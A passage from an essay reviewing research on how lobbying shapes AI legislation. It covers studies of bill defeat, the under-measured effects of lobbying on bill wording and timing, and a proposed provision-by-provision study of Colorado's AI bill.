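Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, combined a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They conclude that early AI bills won support from both parties partly because nobody had settled positions yet, and that bipartisan support became harder to win as lobbying grew more coordinated. Few studies of AI legislation give lobbying a direct role, as this one does. But only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, and the case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show how lobbying affected bills that failed.

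### Defeat, wording and timing

The studies measure different kinds of success, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The best statistical evidence concerns lobbying to block change. Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources helped groups defending existing policy, and Butler and Miller found that opposition predicted failure. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, a study of the 2009 American Clean Energy and Security Act, a climate bill that never became law, also found that lobbying was more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money under the bill. The null results of Camp and colleagues don't contradict this, because the lobbyists in their study were asking for support rather than trying to stop a bill.

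If these findings apply to AI, technology companies should do better at stopping state safety bills than at persuading Congress to override state laws. Advocacy groups should also find it easier to block such an override than to pass federal safety rules. Both predictions have held so far, though other explanations also fit.

These methods mostly miss changes in wording. Kang combined proposals that dealt with the same issue and affected the industries in the same direction, so one-year and three-year extensions of a tax credit counted as one policy. If an industry's lobbying had turned one year into three, the study would have shown no effect. Similarly, a database of AI laws would list New York's RAISE Act as enacted whether the maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million or $1 million. In a later summary, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang called lobbying's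 effect on the content of legislation an important topic for future research.

Researchers probably underestimate lobbying's effect when they ignore what bills contain. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes "constructive lobbying", in which a group offers to support a bill it dislikes in exchange for changes. If the offer works, the bill passes. A statistical study would then record that the group failed to stop the bill, or even that it supported a winner, and would miss the concession the group wanted.

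Timing is just as hard to measure. Gilens checked whether a policy took effect within four years, and Kang checked whether it passed within one two-year Congress. Both would count a proposal as defeated if lobbyists delayed it past the deadline, even if it passed soon afterward. Conversely, any study of bill passage would count Colorado's 2024 AI law as enacted, although no company ever had to comply with it.

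Researchers studying lobbying on AI bills would need to follow each provision from draft to draft, as comparisons of the California and New York bills do, and match the changes with dated records of who wanted them. Colorado is a promising place to try this because its disclosure rules show which side an organization took. Researchers could sort the roughly 150 lobbyists who worked on the August 2025 AI bill by their clients' positions, check which provisions changed after each side became active, and compare those provisions with others in the bill that nobody lobbied on.

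That would still leave the problem of selection, because lobbyists might concentrate on provisions legislators were already willing to change, but it would at least measure the kind of influence that companies and advocacy groups spend much of their time pursuing. Researchers would need evidence of each group's specific requests as well as records of its position, since a group can oppose a bill for several reasons and get its way on only one.
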